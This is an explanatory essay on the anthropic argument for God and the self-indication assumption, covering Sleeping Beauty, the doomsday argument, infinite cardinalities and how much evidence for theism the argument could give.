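# The anthropic argument for God and whether it refutes the self-indication assumption

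## What the self-indication assumption says and why people accept it

The anthropic argument for God infers a perfectly good, all-powerful creator from the fact that you exist. Its chief defender is Matthew Adelstein, who writes on Substack as Bentham's Bulldog. He relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more people you might be. From it he infers that there are as many people as there could possibly be, and he argues that God explains this number far better than naturalism, the hypothesis that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Critics reply that a rule leading to this conclusion must be wrong, or at least needs limits.

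Adelstein and Amos Wollen published a journal version of the argument in 2026. As Adelstein explains in *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence* (2026), they asked only what follows if SIA is true and did not defend SIA itself. The argument therefore needs a separate case for SIA, and most of that case has nothing to do with God.

### The rule

SIA is a way of comparing two hypotheses about the world. Begin with the odds you would give them before taking your own existence into account, the prior odds. Then count the candidates on each hypothesis: the people who, for all you know now, might be you. The rule is

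posterior odds = prior odds × (candidates on the first hypothesis ÷ candidates on the second)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and you are one of the people created. The prior odds of tails to heads are 1 to 1. Tails creates ten people who could be you and heads creates only one, so under the self-indication assumption the posterior odds are 10 to 1, and you should be 10/11, or about 91%, confident of tails. If the coin instead had a 99% chance of landing heads, the odds of tails to heads would start at 1 to 99 and end at 10 to 99, so heads would still be more likely because of the prior.

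The historian Richard Carrier (2025) dismisses the example as self-contradictory because a coin flip is 50/50, and the number of people who result has no effect on how the coin lands. That is true of the coin, but SIA concerns what to believe after the toss, when you have learned something. If a host flips a fair coin and draws one raffle ticket on heads and ten on tails, a guest who hears her own number read out should think tails ten times as likely as heads. A more serious objection than Carrier's depends on whether existing is at all like having your number read out.

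### Who counts as a candidate

SIA counts only candidates, the people you might be given what you know. In a variant of the example, heads produces one person in a red shirt, while tails produces one person in red and nine in blue. When you wake in the dark, you could be any of the ten people in the tails world or the one person in the heads world, so SIA favors tails by 10 to 1. Once the lights come on and you see that your shirt is red, each hypothesis contains exactly one person you might be, and the odds return to 1 to 1. The nine people in blue still exist if the coin landed tails, but they no longer count because you know that you are not one of them.

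SIA gives you no reason to believe in a world with a great many shrimp, because you know you are not a shrimp, so extra shrimp don't add to the observers you might be. Even if you insist that you might in some sense have been a shrimp, a world full of them makes it more likely that you exist in some form and, by the same factor, less likely that you exist as a human, so the two effects cancel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-quoted wording, that you should favour hypotheses with many observers, obscures this. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 1*, is more careful and counts only people in your epistemic situation, meaning people with the same evidence as you, which excludes aliens who can tell that they are not on Earth.

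A common parody of SIA says that if my existence is evidence for many people, then the existence of my chair is evidence for many chairs, and that of my pet rock for many rocks. Adelstein (2024) answers a version of this in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* with the example of finding a blueberry. Finding one suggests that blueberries are common in places like the one where you looked. It does not suggest that the universe is large enough to hold a lot of them, because blueberries in distant galaxies would not have made you any likelier to find this one. Your own existence is different, he argues, because wherever you had turned up, you would have been there to notice. The pet rock is like the blueberry, since rocks you can't see don't make you any likelier to be looking at one. SIA does favour worlds with more people who have your experiences, including the experience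 of seeing a rock, but it favours them because they contain more such people, not because they contain more rocks.

### The rival rule and the doomsday argument

The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), on which you should reason as if you were picked at random from the actual people in your reference class, a group of beings relevantly like you. The proportion of that class in your situation therefore matters, rather than the number. In the dark room, SSA leaves heads and tails at even odds, since everyone wakes in the dark either way. Once you see your red shirt, SSA favours heads by 10 to 1, because everyone has a red shirt if the coin lands heads but only one person in ten does if it lands tails.

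It is hard to decide who belongs in SSA's reference class. Carlsmith imagines a coin toss in which heads yields one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, while tails yields ten humans in white rooms. You are a human in a white room. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA favours tails by 10 to 1, and if they don't, it leaves the odds even. The facts about the coin and the room don't determine whether they belong. SIA doesn't depend on that choice, because you know you aren't a chimpanzee and it counts only the humans you could be. There are ten if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so SIA favours tails by 10 to 1.

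The best-known consequence of SSA is the doomsday argument, which says that your early place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. Suppose there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in all, with even prior odds, and your own birth rank is about 100 billion. If you are a random pick from all humans, the chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely under the smaller total, so your credence in that total should rise from 50% to about 99.9%.

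SIA blocks this argument. Before you know your rank, you could be any of the humans who ever live. The larger total includes 1,000 times as many people you could be, so SIA gives it an initial advantage of 1,000 to 1, and learning your rank cancels that advantage.

| What you take into account | Odds, larger total to smaller: SSA | Odds, larger total to smaller: SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
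| You exist, rank unknown | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Your rank is about 100 billion | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

It seems better to describe this as SIA giving you no reason to change your credence in either hypothesis once you know your rank, because there is exactly one person you might be on each. Carlsmith dislikes describing it as two enormous shifts that happen to cancel. SIA also doesn't change the weight of any independent evidence that humanity will end soon, such as evidence about the risk of war or disease.

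Avoiding an unwelcome conclusion is a weak reason to adopt a rule, and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković complained in 2001 that little else supported SIA.

### Elga's argument

A better reason comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put you to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes you forget the first waking. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2, arguing that you always knew you would wake and so have learned nothing new. Elga (2000) argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

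His reasoning is easier to follow with people in place of days. Heads creates only Jon. Tails creates Jon and Jack. You are one of the people created, and you cannot tell which. That leaves three possibilities:

- you are Jon and the coin landed heads;
- you are Jon and the coin landed tails;
- you are Jack and the coin landed tails.

If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would have no evidence that you were Jon rather than Jack, so the two tails possibilities deserve equal credence. If you learned instead that you were Jon, you should give heads and tails equal credence, because Jon exists whichever way the coin lands and the discovery therefore seems irrelevant to the toss. All three possibilities are then equally likely, at 1/3 each. Two of them involve tails, so tails is twice as likely as heads, which matches the 2 to 1 ratio of candidates. With ten people on tails, there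 are eleven equally likely possibilities, and the same reasoning gives the 10 to 1 odds of the first example.

The first step is a principle of indifference between people with the same evidence. Hardly anyone objects to applying it to Jon and Jack, but it causes trouble in other cases. Some cosmologies contain vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form for a moment from random fluctuations of matter and have false memories. If you must be indifferent between yourself and every such brain that shares your experiences, you should think you are probably one of them. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines views that drop indifference and permit some bias against being a deluded brain. It finds that this bias creates problems of its own, in puzzles about when to let your credence follow the known chances.

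Halfers object to the second step. A halfer keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 and assigns 1/4 each to tails and being Jon, and to tails and being Jack. If she then learns that she is Jon, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. She accepts this result because she might have been Jack on tails, so being Jon is some evidence for heads.

In *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, Adelstein traces the dispute to one principle: how likely you are to be one person rather than another doesn't depend on whether a third person exists. For example, Fred's existence can't affect whether you are more likely to be Bob or James. SIA follows if this holds for every pair, since each extra candidate adds a share of probability and reduces the others' shares only when you rescale the total to 1. The principle is attractive, but supporters of SSA already reject it, because on SSA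 Jack's presence in the tails world makes it less likely that you are Jon there. The principle therefore won't persuade a determined halfer, though changing when the coin is tossed might.

### The coin not yet flipped

Elga pointed out that the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they need the result only to decide what to do on Tuesday. Adelstein builds the main argument of his 2024 *Synthese* paper on cases like this.

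Suppose the first person who ever lives will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, nobody else will ever exist. If it lands tails, 999 more people will follow. You are one of these people, and like everyone else early in life, you don't know your place in the order of births. The toss may therefore already have happened, so "heads" here means the hypothesis that the coin lands heads, whether the toss is in the past or the future.

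If you reject SIA, the larger population on tails gives you no reason to favour tails, so you give heads a probability of 1/2. You are certain to be the first person if the coin lands heads, but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being first if it lands tails. When you learn that you are first, the odds therefore become 1,000 to 1 for heads by Bayes's theorem. But the first person has not tossed the coin yet, so you are almost certain that a fair coin still in your hand will land heads, and your only reason is that tails would bring many people into existence later.

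In Adelstein's own version, Adam learns that he is the first human and that God will give him a wife and billions of descendants unless 20 coins all land heads. The chance of 20 heads is roughly one in a million. But if the alternative is a total of 10 billion people, Adam would be very unlikely to be the first of them. Without SIA, this evidence outweighs the odds against 20 heads, and Adam should consider 20 heads about 9,500 times as likely as not.

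SIA removes this oddity. Before the first person knows her place, she favours tails by 1,000 to 1, because there are 1,000 people she could be if the coin lands tails and only one if it lands heads. Learning that she is first brings the odds back to even. The argument also works in reverse. If the first person should give her untossed coin even odds, and on tails she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being first, then Bayes's theorem implies that before she knew her place she should have thought tails 1,000 times as likely as heads, as SIA says.

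One way out is to refuse the update, keeping your credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after you learn that you are first. Adelstein finds a view like this in David Builes's 2020 dissertation. The view breaks the ordinary rule that evidence more likely on one hypothesis should raise your credence in it. It also lets you predict how your credence will change. Learning that you are a later person would make you certain of tails, while learning that you are first would leave your credence in tails at 1/2. So before you learn your position, you can expect your credence in tails to rise, on average, from 50% to about 75%. But if you expect that, your credence should already be about 75%.

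Bostrom instead accepts the strange result. In his case of Lazy Adam, the first man resolves to father a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. On SSA, he can then expect the deer. Bostrom replies that nothing in the case causes the deer to come, and that probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual positions. Adelstein objects instead that Adam's confidence is unjustified, whether or not he turns out to be wrong.

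A supporter of SSA could avoid the conclusion that Adam should expect the deer by leaving future people out of the reference class. But in the ignorant stage you don't know whether the others are in your future or your past, so you cannot exclude them as people you could not be. Of the replies, Bostrom's is the most consistent, and it shows how much a halfer has to accept.

SIA has implications like those in these cases, but about the past. If a poker game a century ago decided how many people would exist, SIA can imply that you should be confident the players drew very unlikely hands. Adelstein finds this tolerable because we often infer improbable past events from what they would explain now, whereas a future event can't explain anything you have already seen. Critics find it less tolerable. Their standard example is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to settle a question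 in cosmology without looking at the experiments.

### Can your own existence be evidence?

Many people feel that the argument goes wrong earlier, when it treats your existence as evidence. You could never have found that you did not exist, so finding that you do seems unable to favour any hypothesis on which somebody is around to make the observation. *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer, generalises this into the principle that mere existence cannot count against a hypothesis that predicts observers, so long as the hypothesis describes the world without words like "I" or "now".

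Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, answers that the objection confuses two kinds of certainty. You should give your own existence credence 1, as you should any evidence once you have it, but it does not follow that you had to exist. Hansen models the doomsday case with two possible totals, one trillion people or two trillion, and treats "you" as a possible person whose place is in either the first trillion or the second. This makes four combinations, each with probability 1/4. You do not exist in the combination where the total is one trillion and your place is in the second trillion. Learning that you exist rules out that combination and raises the probability of the larger total from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that you are in the first trillion rules out another and lowers it back to 1/2. The doomsday conclusion requires assuming instead that nature first guaranteed your existence and only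 then arranged the rest of the world around you, which is the bias in Hansen's title.

The model treats people as if a lottery had assigned souls to bodies. Hansen grants that this is implausible as metaphysics and defends it only as a way of setting credences. *The Identity Symmetry Argument Against SIA*, a LessWrong post, challenges this approach. Learning that someone exists leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, and whoever exists has to be someone in particular. So how can learning that this person is Eric, or Sarah, or John raise the probability of tails to 2/3?

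Eric's existence is evidence for a larger population if you fixed on him as a possible person beforehand and then discovered that he exists, but not if you looked at whoever turned up and asked his name. SIA treats "I exist" as a discovery of the first kind. Adelstein supports this by imagining an enormous number of eggs, of which either all or only a few million will hatch into people. He thinks someone who hatches should conclude that they all do, at least if she had a moment inside the shell to work out the odds, and he doubts that the moment could matter. An opponent can answer that each egg holds a definite individual waiting to see whether she will exist, which real life may lack. A commenter on Adelstein's earlier post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* similarly objects that how you should reason depends on the process that actually created you, and that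 nobody has shown that it picked you from a stock of possible people.

Elga's argument is the stronger reply, because it needs no such stock. You exist in all three of its possibilities, as Jon or as Jack, so it never assigns a probability to your not existing. Someone who thinks "I exist" is worthless as evidence still has to divide her credence among the three. If she thinks she is equally likely to be Jon or Jack given tails, and would give heads and tails equal credence on learning she is Jon, she will give tails 2/3.

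## From more people to the largest possible number of people

The examples so far compared two finite populations, and SIA multiplied the odds by the ratio between them. Adelstein lets that ratio grow without limit. Suppose you initially think the universe is equally likely to contain a million candidates or infinitely many. SIA would favor a universe with a billion candidates over the smaller one by 1,000 to 1, and a universe with a trillion by a million to 1. An infinite population is larger than any of these, so the odds in its favor exceed any finite number, and you should become certain of it unless you initially gave it zero probability. The infinitely many people must be candidates, but an infinite universe probably contains infinitely many candidates. If every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, infinitely many people have exactly your experiences.

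Adelstein softens this slightly by noting that nobody should be certain of SIA itself. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, looks for a prior that would avoid the certainty. Gunter chooses the final credences first, including a decent chance that the universe is finite, and then divides each by the corresponding number of observers to get the prior. The calculation uses surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers and allow ordinary arithmetic with them. The resulting prior avoids the certainty, but only by giving infinite universes an infinitely small share of the probability, which is hard to justify when many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite.

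### Larger and smaller infinities

The argument for God relies on some infinities being larger than others. If SIA favored infinitely many people but didn't favor larger infinities over smaller ones, an atheist could satisfy it by accepting an infinite universe.

Two sets have the same size, or cardinality, if you can pair off their members one to one. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because you can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on without leaving any out. Mathematicians call this size aleph-null.

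Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are too big to pair off in this way, because a set always has more subsets than members. The set {1, 2} has two members and four subsets: the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. For an infinite case, suppose each whole number is paired with a set of whole numbers, and no set is left out. The numbers that don't belong to the sets they are paired with form a set of their own. Since no set is left out, this one is also paired with a number, say 17. If 17 belongs to this set, it belongs to the set it is paired with and should have been excluded. If 17 doesn't belong, it meets the condition for being included. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the pairing must have left out a set.

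There are beth-one sets of whole numbers. There are also beth-one real numbers, the numbers you can write with an endless decimal expansion, and beth-two sets of real numbers. Since the proof works for any set, there is always a larger size.

Adelstein reasons that if a hypothesis gets ten times as much support from predicting ten times as many people, it gets infinitely more support from predicting infinitely more people. A hypothesis with beth-one people is therefore better supported than one with aleph-null, and a hypothesis with beth-two is better supported still. An ordinary infinite universe contains only aleph-null people, so it does worse than any hypothesis with more, and Adelstein thinks God is the most likely source of a larger number.

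The ratio can behave differently when the numbers are infinite. Joe Carlsmith imagines that God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and presses it once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Two groups of aleph-null people still make aleph-null people in total, since you can number everyone with the whole numbers by alternating between the groups. SIA then seems to give tails no advantage, even though God presses the button twice.

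### How many people could there be?

Adelstein builds up to the largest number in stages, which he summarises in *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence*. There could be a copy of him for every possible height, and there are as many heights as positive real numbers, so there are at least beth-one possible people. Most of those copies would know from their height that they were not him, but beth-one of them would be within a thousandth of a millimetre of his height, a difference too small to notice.

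He reaches beth-two by considering arrangements of matter. A region of space contains beth-one points. If each point can be in either of two states, there is one arrangement for every set of points, so there are beth-two arrangements. Scrambling the points in somebody's hand in all these ways gives beth-two possible people.

*keeping it less than real against possible people or worlds*, a LessWrong post by a physicist, traces this count to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals* and disputes it. Almost all the beth-two arrangements are wildly discontinuous, with matter present at some points and absent at others however closely you look. The wave functions that describe particles in quantum mechanics are continuous, and there are only beth-one continuous functions. Because a continuous function cannot jump, its values at the points whose coordinates are fractions determine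 its values everywhere, and there are only aleph-null such points.

The post goes further, arguing that a brain of ordinary size can be in only finitely many meaningfully different states, because moving one proton by a millionth of a nanometre makes no difference to anyone's experience. Allowing brains of every size raises the number to aleph-null. The author admits that none of this is rigorous and offers the corresponding claim about whole universes as a gut feeling.

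The point about continuity seems right if "possible" means possible under physics like ours. Adelstein can reply that other physics is possible, but then he is relying on a broader idea of possibility than the hand example suggests. The point about brain states is less damaging because it concerns the number of kinds of experience, not the number of people, and two people on distant planets with identical brains are still two candidates.

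Adelstein's better argument, which he takes from the philosopher Alexander Pruss, also uses duplicates. If you could copy our world any number of times, no infinite size could be the number of possible people, because you could make more copies than that. There would be too many possible people to form a set, which Adelstein also calls absolute infinity. *Cardinality and worlds* (Pruss 2016) gives a compact version with photons. For every size, there is a possible world with exactly that many photons. No set contains all sizes, because any set of them leaves out a larger one, so no set contains all possible worlds. The argument works equally well with people. If all possible people formed a set, no world could contain more people than that set, but some possible world would have to contain more.

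Wolfgang Schwarz is uneasy about treating every infinite size as a separate way the world could be. In *On the cardinality of worlds*, he points out that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether any size lies between aleph-null and beth-one, and that there may be no fact of the matter. If there is none, saying that there are as many things as points on a line would not settle where that size falls in the sequence of infinite sizes starting from aleph-null. This does not undermine Adelstein's comparison of aleph-null, beth-one and beth-two, because Cantor's proof puts them in order whatever lies between them. The step past every size is more vulnerable, because it needs a distinct possibility for each one.

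There is also a gap between how many people are possible and how many could exist together. Cotnoir's *A Defense of Mereological Universalism*, a paper on parts and wholes, uses the example of angels that can share a single point of space. One view is that, for any infinite size, that many angels could share the point, but there could never be so many that they exceeded every size at once. The same view about people would be a serious problem for Adelstein. Pruss's photon argument shows at most that the people across all possible worlds are too many to form a set. SIA favours worlds based on how many people exist in them, and perhaps every world has some definite number of people that another world exceeds.

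Modal realism, Lewis's view that every possible world exists as concretely as ours, implies that all those people exist. Sider (2009), in *Williamson's Many Necessary Existents*, sets out Daniel Nolan's argument that modal realists must accept more individuals than any set can hold if there could be any number of things, however large. Pruss objects in *The cardinality objection to David Lewis's modal realism* that if worlds are physical things, they ought to form a set, and they don't. Adelstein's God would also have to create a collection too large to form a set, so anyone who thinks that concrete things must form a set has a reason to doubt both views.

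### Counting people or counting the share who exist

So far SIA has favoured hypotheses with more candidates. A restricted version instead favours hypotheses on which a larger share of the possible candidates exist. The two versions agree whenever the possible people are the same on every hypothesis, as in Adelstein's egg example, where hatching is evidence that a larger share of the eggs hatched. They disagree when hypotheses differ over who is possible. Suppose there are beth-one possible people on one theory and beth-two on another, and everyone possible exists on both. The restricted version favours neither theory, because the share is the same. The unrestricted version favours the second theory infinitely, because more people exist on it.

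Adelstein needs the unrestricted version. Otherwise an atheist could hold that there are only aleph-null possible people and that an infinite universe contains them all. Adelstein finds this odd because it seems to require a limited stock of souls, so that a couple might fail to have a child because every soul was already in use. But under the restricted version, the smaller number of people doesn't count against the view of an atheist who accepts this oddity.

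Adelstein objects to the restricted version by pointing to necessitarianism, the view that nothing could have happened except what did. If that is true, everyone possible exists, even if only a handful of people do. The restricted version would therefore make your existence enormously strong evidence for necessitarianism over any theory on which many more people exist but most possible people do not. It is hard to believe that existing tells you so much about what is possible.

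He also imagines a species called Zorgs. To illustrate with finite numbers, suppose there are 1,000 Zorgs, and you don't yet know whether you are a Zorg or a human. There are either 10 possible humans or 1,000, and in each case they all exist. The restricted version gives the two theories even odds. Then you learn that you are human, which had about a 1% chance if there are 10 humans and 50% if there are 1,000, so you should favour the larger number by about 50 to 1. Without the Zorgs, you would have stayed at even odds. The unrestricted version gives 100 to 1 with or without Zorgs. Anyone who agrees that Zorgs are irrelevant to how many humans there are should prefer the unrestricted version, although supporters of SSA already accept that sort of dependence on outsiders.

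The egg example does not help Adelstein here because it supports both versions equally. He needs Elga's argument, which does not rely on a stock of possible people, to work for infinite numbers.

### Elga's argument with infinitely many people

In Adelstein's infinite case, aleph-null people exist whatever happens. Someone then tosses a fair coin, and if it lands tails, beth-one more people are created. You don't know whether you are one of the original people, who are called "early".

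Elga's reasoning says that being early and the coin landing heads is exactly as likely as being early and its landing tails, because the early people exist either way and the coin is fair. On heads everyone is early. So

probability of heads = probability of tails × chance of being early, given tails

In the earlier case, there was one person at first, and 999 more followed if the coin landed tails. Given tails, the chance of being the first person was 1 in 1,000, so tails was 1,000 times as likely as heads. In the infinite case, Adelstein takes the corresponding chance to be zero or infinitely small, because beth-one is a larger infinity than aleph-null. Tails is then infinitely more likely than heads.

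The natural reason for the zero chance is that you are equally likely to be anyone. Among infinitely many people, each must then have probability zero, since any positive share would add up to more than 1 over enough people. Ordinary probability theory lets you add the probabilities of aleph-null separate possibilities, and aleph-null zeros add up to zero, so the chance that you are early on tails is zero. But the same sum applies on heads, where you are also one of infinitely many people, each with probability zero. The total is again zero, when it should be 1. Gunter notes that no ordinary probability distribution gives equal shares to aleph-null people.

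You can drop the rule that lets you add infinitely many probabilities at once, as some mathematical theories do. The early people can then have a total probability of 1 on heads, even though each person's probability is zero. But for the same reason they can have a positive total on tails, so the step Adelstein needs no longer follows.

Or you can assume that groups of the same size are equally likely to include you. On tails this gives the result he wants, because the early people are one of infinitely many separate groups of that size. On heads it produces a contradiction. Suppose the early people are numbered 1, 2, 3, .... The multiples of four are as numerous as all the even numbers, and so are the even numbers that are not multiples of four. Each of these two groups must therefore have the same probability as the even-numbered people as a whole. Since the two groups together make up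 the even-numbered people, that probability must equal twice itself, so it is zero. The odd-numbered people get zero by similar reasoning, yet everyone has an odd or even number, so the two probabilities should add up to one. That a larger infinity outweighs a smaller one is now an extra assumption, which Elga's argument does not supply, though it may still seem obvious.

### Density and divergence

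As a repair, Gunter suggests replacing the number of observers with their density, the number per unit of volume. In an infinite universe, one would measure the density inside a sphere around any starting point and let the sphere grow. If the density approaches a single value, one would use that value.

The density doesn't always settle on one value. Gunter describes a flat universe of alternating full and empty rings, each with as much area as everything inside it. As the disc grows, its density keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. In another example, observers fill narrow wedges that point in four directions. Growing circles give a density of 1/9, while growing squares give a density that depends on how the squares are turned. Gunter thinks our universe is unlikely to have such a structure. But a commenter on *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, Adelstein's post on infinite anthropics,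 points out that a collection has a density only relative to some order. By rearranging the whole numbers, you can give the primes any density you like. Even in the usual order, the proportion of numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps moving between about 11% and 56%. People in separate universes have no natural order, because they don't share a space in which to have positions.

Even where density works, it does not support Adelstein's argument, which needs SIA to favour larger infinities of people over smaller ones. A rule that favours crowded universes does not favour beth-two people over aleph-null, so it makes SIA usable for some infinite worlds by giving up that preference.

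Suppose we keep that step. If every definite number of people is possible and none is the largest, then for any hypothesis, SIA favors another with a larger infinity, so it favors no hypothesis over all the others. Adelstein answers that nothing exceeds absolute infinity and that all absolutely infinite collections are the same size. This answer depends on whether so many people could exist together, which Cotnoir's argument about angels puts in doubt.

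The same breakdown can happen with finite populations. If the prior probability is 1/2 that there are 2 candidates, 1/4 that there are 4, 1/8 that there are 8, and so on, SIA multiplies each probability by the number of candidates and gives every hypothesis a weight of 1. Infinitely many equal weights cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, so SIA gives no probabilities. Avoiding this would therefore require priors that fall quickly enough as populations grow, as well as excluding infinite populations.

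### Should SIA stop at finite cases?

Adelstein credits the philosopher Robin Collins with the suggestion that SIA applies only to finite collections, or that it favors there being infinitely many people but doesn't favor larger infinities over smaller ones. Adelstein replies that the arguments for SIA carry over to infinite collections, and he offers the coin that adds beth-one people as proof. Given the problem with that case, his reply is weaker than it looks. The finite argument relies on equal shares, which don't exist in infinite collections, so there is a reason to set the limit where Collins does.

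Aron Wall, a physicist and a Christian, raises a related objection that Adelstein calls by far the best one against SIA. Wall finds SIA plausible and elegant for finite populations, but argues that in an infinite population it destroys our confidence in induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Suppose beth-two people exist, of whom beth-two live where induction works and another beth-two live where it will fail. Neither group is larger, so you can't compare their sizes to work out how likely the sun is to rise for you tomorrow.

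When there are infinitely many people, whether the deceived ones seem rare can depend on how everyone is arranged. Imagine an endless row of galaxies, each with 10 billion people who can trust their senses and one who is deceived. Now move the deceived people from the first 100 trillion galaxies into the first galaxy, those from the next 100 trillion into the second, and so on. Every galaxy now has 10,000 deceived people for each one who isn't, although you have only moved people around. So if your chance of being deceived depends only on how many people are deceived and how many aren't, it has no definite value.

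Adelstein is optimistic that somebody will find a better way to do the mathematics, perhaps one that resembles density. The commenter on his post is pessimistic, arguing that mathematicians have spent much of the century-long history of modern probability theory working out where probabilities make sense and where they don't.

He also denies that credences must come from counting people. If infinitely many copies of you each roll a die, aleph-null of them roll a six and aleph-null roll something else, but you should still be 5/6 confident of not rolling a six. Similarly, he says, someone who believes that God loves her can expect God not to let her be generally deceived, however many people are deceived. That seems a fair answer for someone who already believes in God. It is less help to someone using SIA to decide whether God exists, because she needs to trust her reasoning before she reaches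 the conclusion.

His most effective reply is that Wall has no better option. Suppose you are one of infinitely many people, each in a separate numbered room. Equal credence in every room produces the puzzles above, so Wall rejects it and lets credence fall as the room numbers rise. If you give room 1 a credence of 1/2, room 2 a credence of 1/4, and so on, you should be 99.9% confident that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and so should everyone else. If everyone bets accordingly, ten people win and infinitely many lose. Different credences change the number of winners but never make it infinite. Rearranging the rooms doesn't help Wall, because it doesn't change how many people win or lose.

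This shows that Wall's credences are bad advice, but not what credences to have instead, and Adelstein admits that he doesn't know. Wall answers that a theory which becomes paradoxical if some quantity has a certain value is in more trouble if it also implies that the quantity has that value. SIA breaks down in infinite worlds and also makes you sure that you live in one. Adelstein replies that infinite worlds are possible whether or not you accept SIA, so everyone needs some way to reason about them. He has a point, because even a small credence in such a world leaves part of your calculation undefined. But someone with a small credence in it can still reason normally about finite worlds, whereas SIA rules those worlds out.

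Carlsmith is less worried by this. In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), he prefers SIA to SSA and takes some comfort from the fact that infinity causes similar problems elsewhere. Expected utility theory, which ranks choices by their probability-weighted average payoff, goes wrong when payoffs can be infinite. So do theories in population ethics that add up the value of everyone's lives. In a passage that Adelstein quotes, Carlsmith says that these problems are not good ones to have, but that they put SIA in "good (or at least, respectable) company".

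The comparison with expected utility theory is a reason to keep using SIA for coins and finite populations, just as people keep using expected utility for insurance and medicine. But few of them would rely much on expected utility theory when the payoffs are infinite. Adelstein's argument for God requires trusting SIA in infinite cases, because it depends on SIA definitely favoring larger infinities over smaller ones.

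## From the number of people to God

Suppose that, despite these doubts, SIA establishes that there are as many people as there could be. The argument brings in God only at this point, to explain that number. The last step compares the probability of the largest possible population if theism is true with its probability if theism is false, where theism is the claim that a perfectly good and all-powerful God exists. The first probability divided by the second is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies your prior odds of theism.

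God could create as many people as there are possible people without creating every possible person, because part of an infinite collection can be as large as the whole. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example. Adelstein supposes that God creates a vast number of other universes, so these people would not all live in ours.

### Would God create that many people?

Adelstein reasons that it is good to create someone who will have a good life, since most of us think our parents did something good in having us. A perfectly good God would therefore want to create people, and nothing limits how many an all-powerful God can create. *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence* argues that such a God would have no reason to stop after one universe, or even a hundred. In an early version of the argument, Adelstein put the probability of your existing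 if there is a God at a cautious 50%, which left room for the possibility that creating people is not good, or that God may be content to create only some of them.

Some theists hold that God would have no reason to create anything, because God alone is perfect. Adelstein answers that God may be the best single thing, but God together with billions of happy people is better. He also thinks the objection is irrelevant, because everyone in the debate already knows that people exist and the argument concerns how many. If theists had to explain why God would create at all, atheists would have to explain why a universe without God contains conscious life, and nobody could assess one argument without settling all the others.

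That is a fair answer to someone who thinks God would create nothing, but not to someone who thinks God would create only a little. Adelstein concedes that most theologians seem to believe we are alone, and the God they believe in is no more likely than physics to produce beth-two people. The claim that God has no reason to stop also assumes that there is a largest possible population. If every possible population could have been larger, God has to stop somewhere, and as a commenter on the July 2026 post observes, God's choice of size is then as arbitrary as the size of an atheist's multiverse.

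God's goodness also restricts which universes there can be. Donahue (2025), in *Does science undermine the theistic multiverse?*, points out that a multiverse made by God should contain only universes above some threshold of value, but the multiverses that physicists propose have no such threshold. Donahue considers five ways to reconcile the two and thinks only adjusting the scientific theories could work. A theist therefore can't attribute a physicist's multiverse to God without changing the theory behind it.

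### Would that many people exist without God?

A single universe like ours is too small to hold more than aleph-null people, even if it goes on forever. Builes argues in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* that each person takes up some volume, and every volume contains a point whose coordinates are all fractions. There are only aleph-null such points, so if people don't overlap, there can be at most aleph-null of them.

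Adelstein says that eternal inflation, the theory that space keeps expanding and producing new universes, also gives only aleph-null people. He allows that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, might give somewhat more. But however many branches there are, there are more possible collections of branches, so he thinks there could always have been more people than the branches contain. He knows of no physical theory that gives the largest number of people.

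One way around the limit on how many people a single universe can hold is to suppose that people overlap. Adelstein considers this one of the best options for an atheist: perhaps each brain has too many conscious parts to form a set. But on the usual view of space, the points in a brain form only beth-two collections. Even if every collection had a mind, which is hard to believe, the total would be only beth-two.

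### Why the evidence for God is finite

SIA gives infinitely strong support to the largest population over any smaller one. But any other hypothesis with the largest population gets the same boost as the hypothesis that God exists, so SIA doesn't favor God over those alternatives.

Suppose your prior for theism is 1%. You think there is a 50% chance that God, if real, would create the largest population, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that this population would exist if there is no God. Before you consider your own existence, you give 0.5% to God creating the largest population and about 0.1% to that population existing without God. SIA eliminates everything else. The two remaining possibilities contain the same number of people, so their ratio stays at about 5 to 1, and your credence in theism rises to about 83%. The Bayes factor is 50% divided by 0.1%, or 500.

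The result depends heavily on the second figure. If you had given 5% to the largest population without God, the Bayes factor would have been 10, and a 1% prior would have risen to only 9%. In the comments on the July 2026 post, Adelstein suggests a factor of between 30 and 1,000, provided that SIA is true and favours the largest infinity. In the post itself, he says that the argument may rule out 99% of the probability that atheists spread over their hypotheses, which would leave 1% and so give a factor of at most 100.

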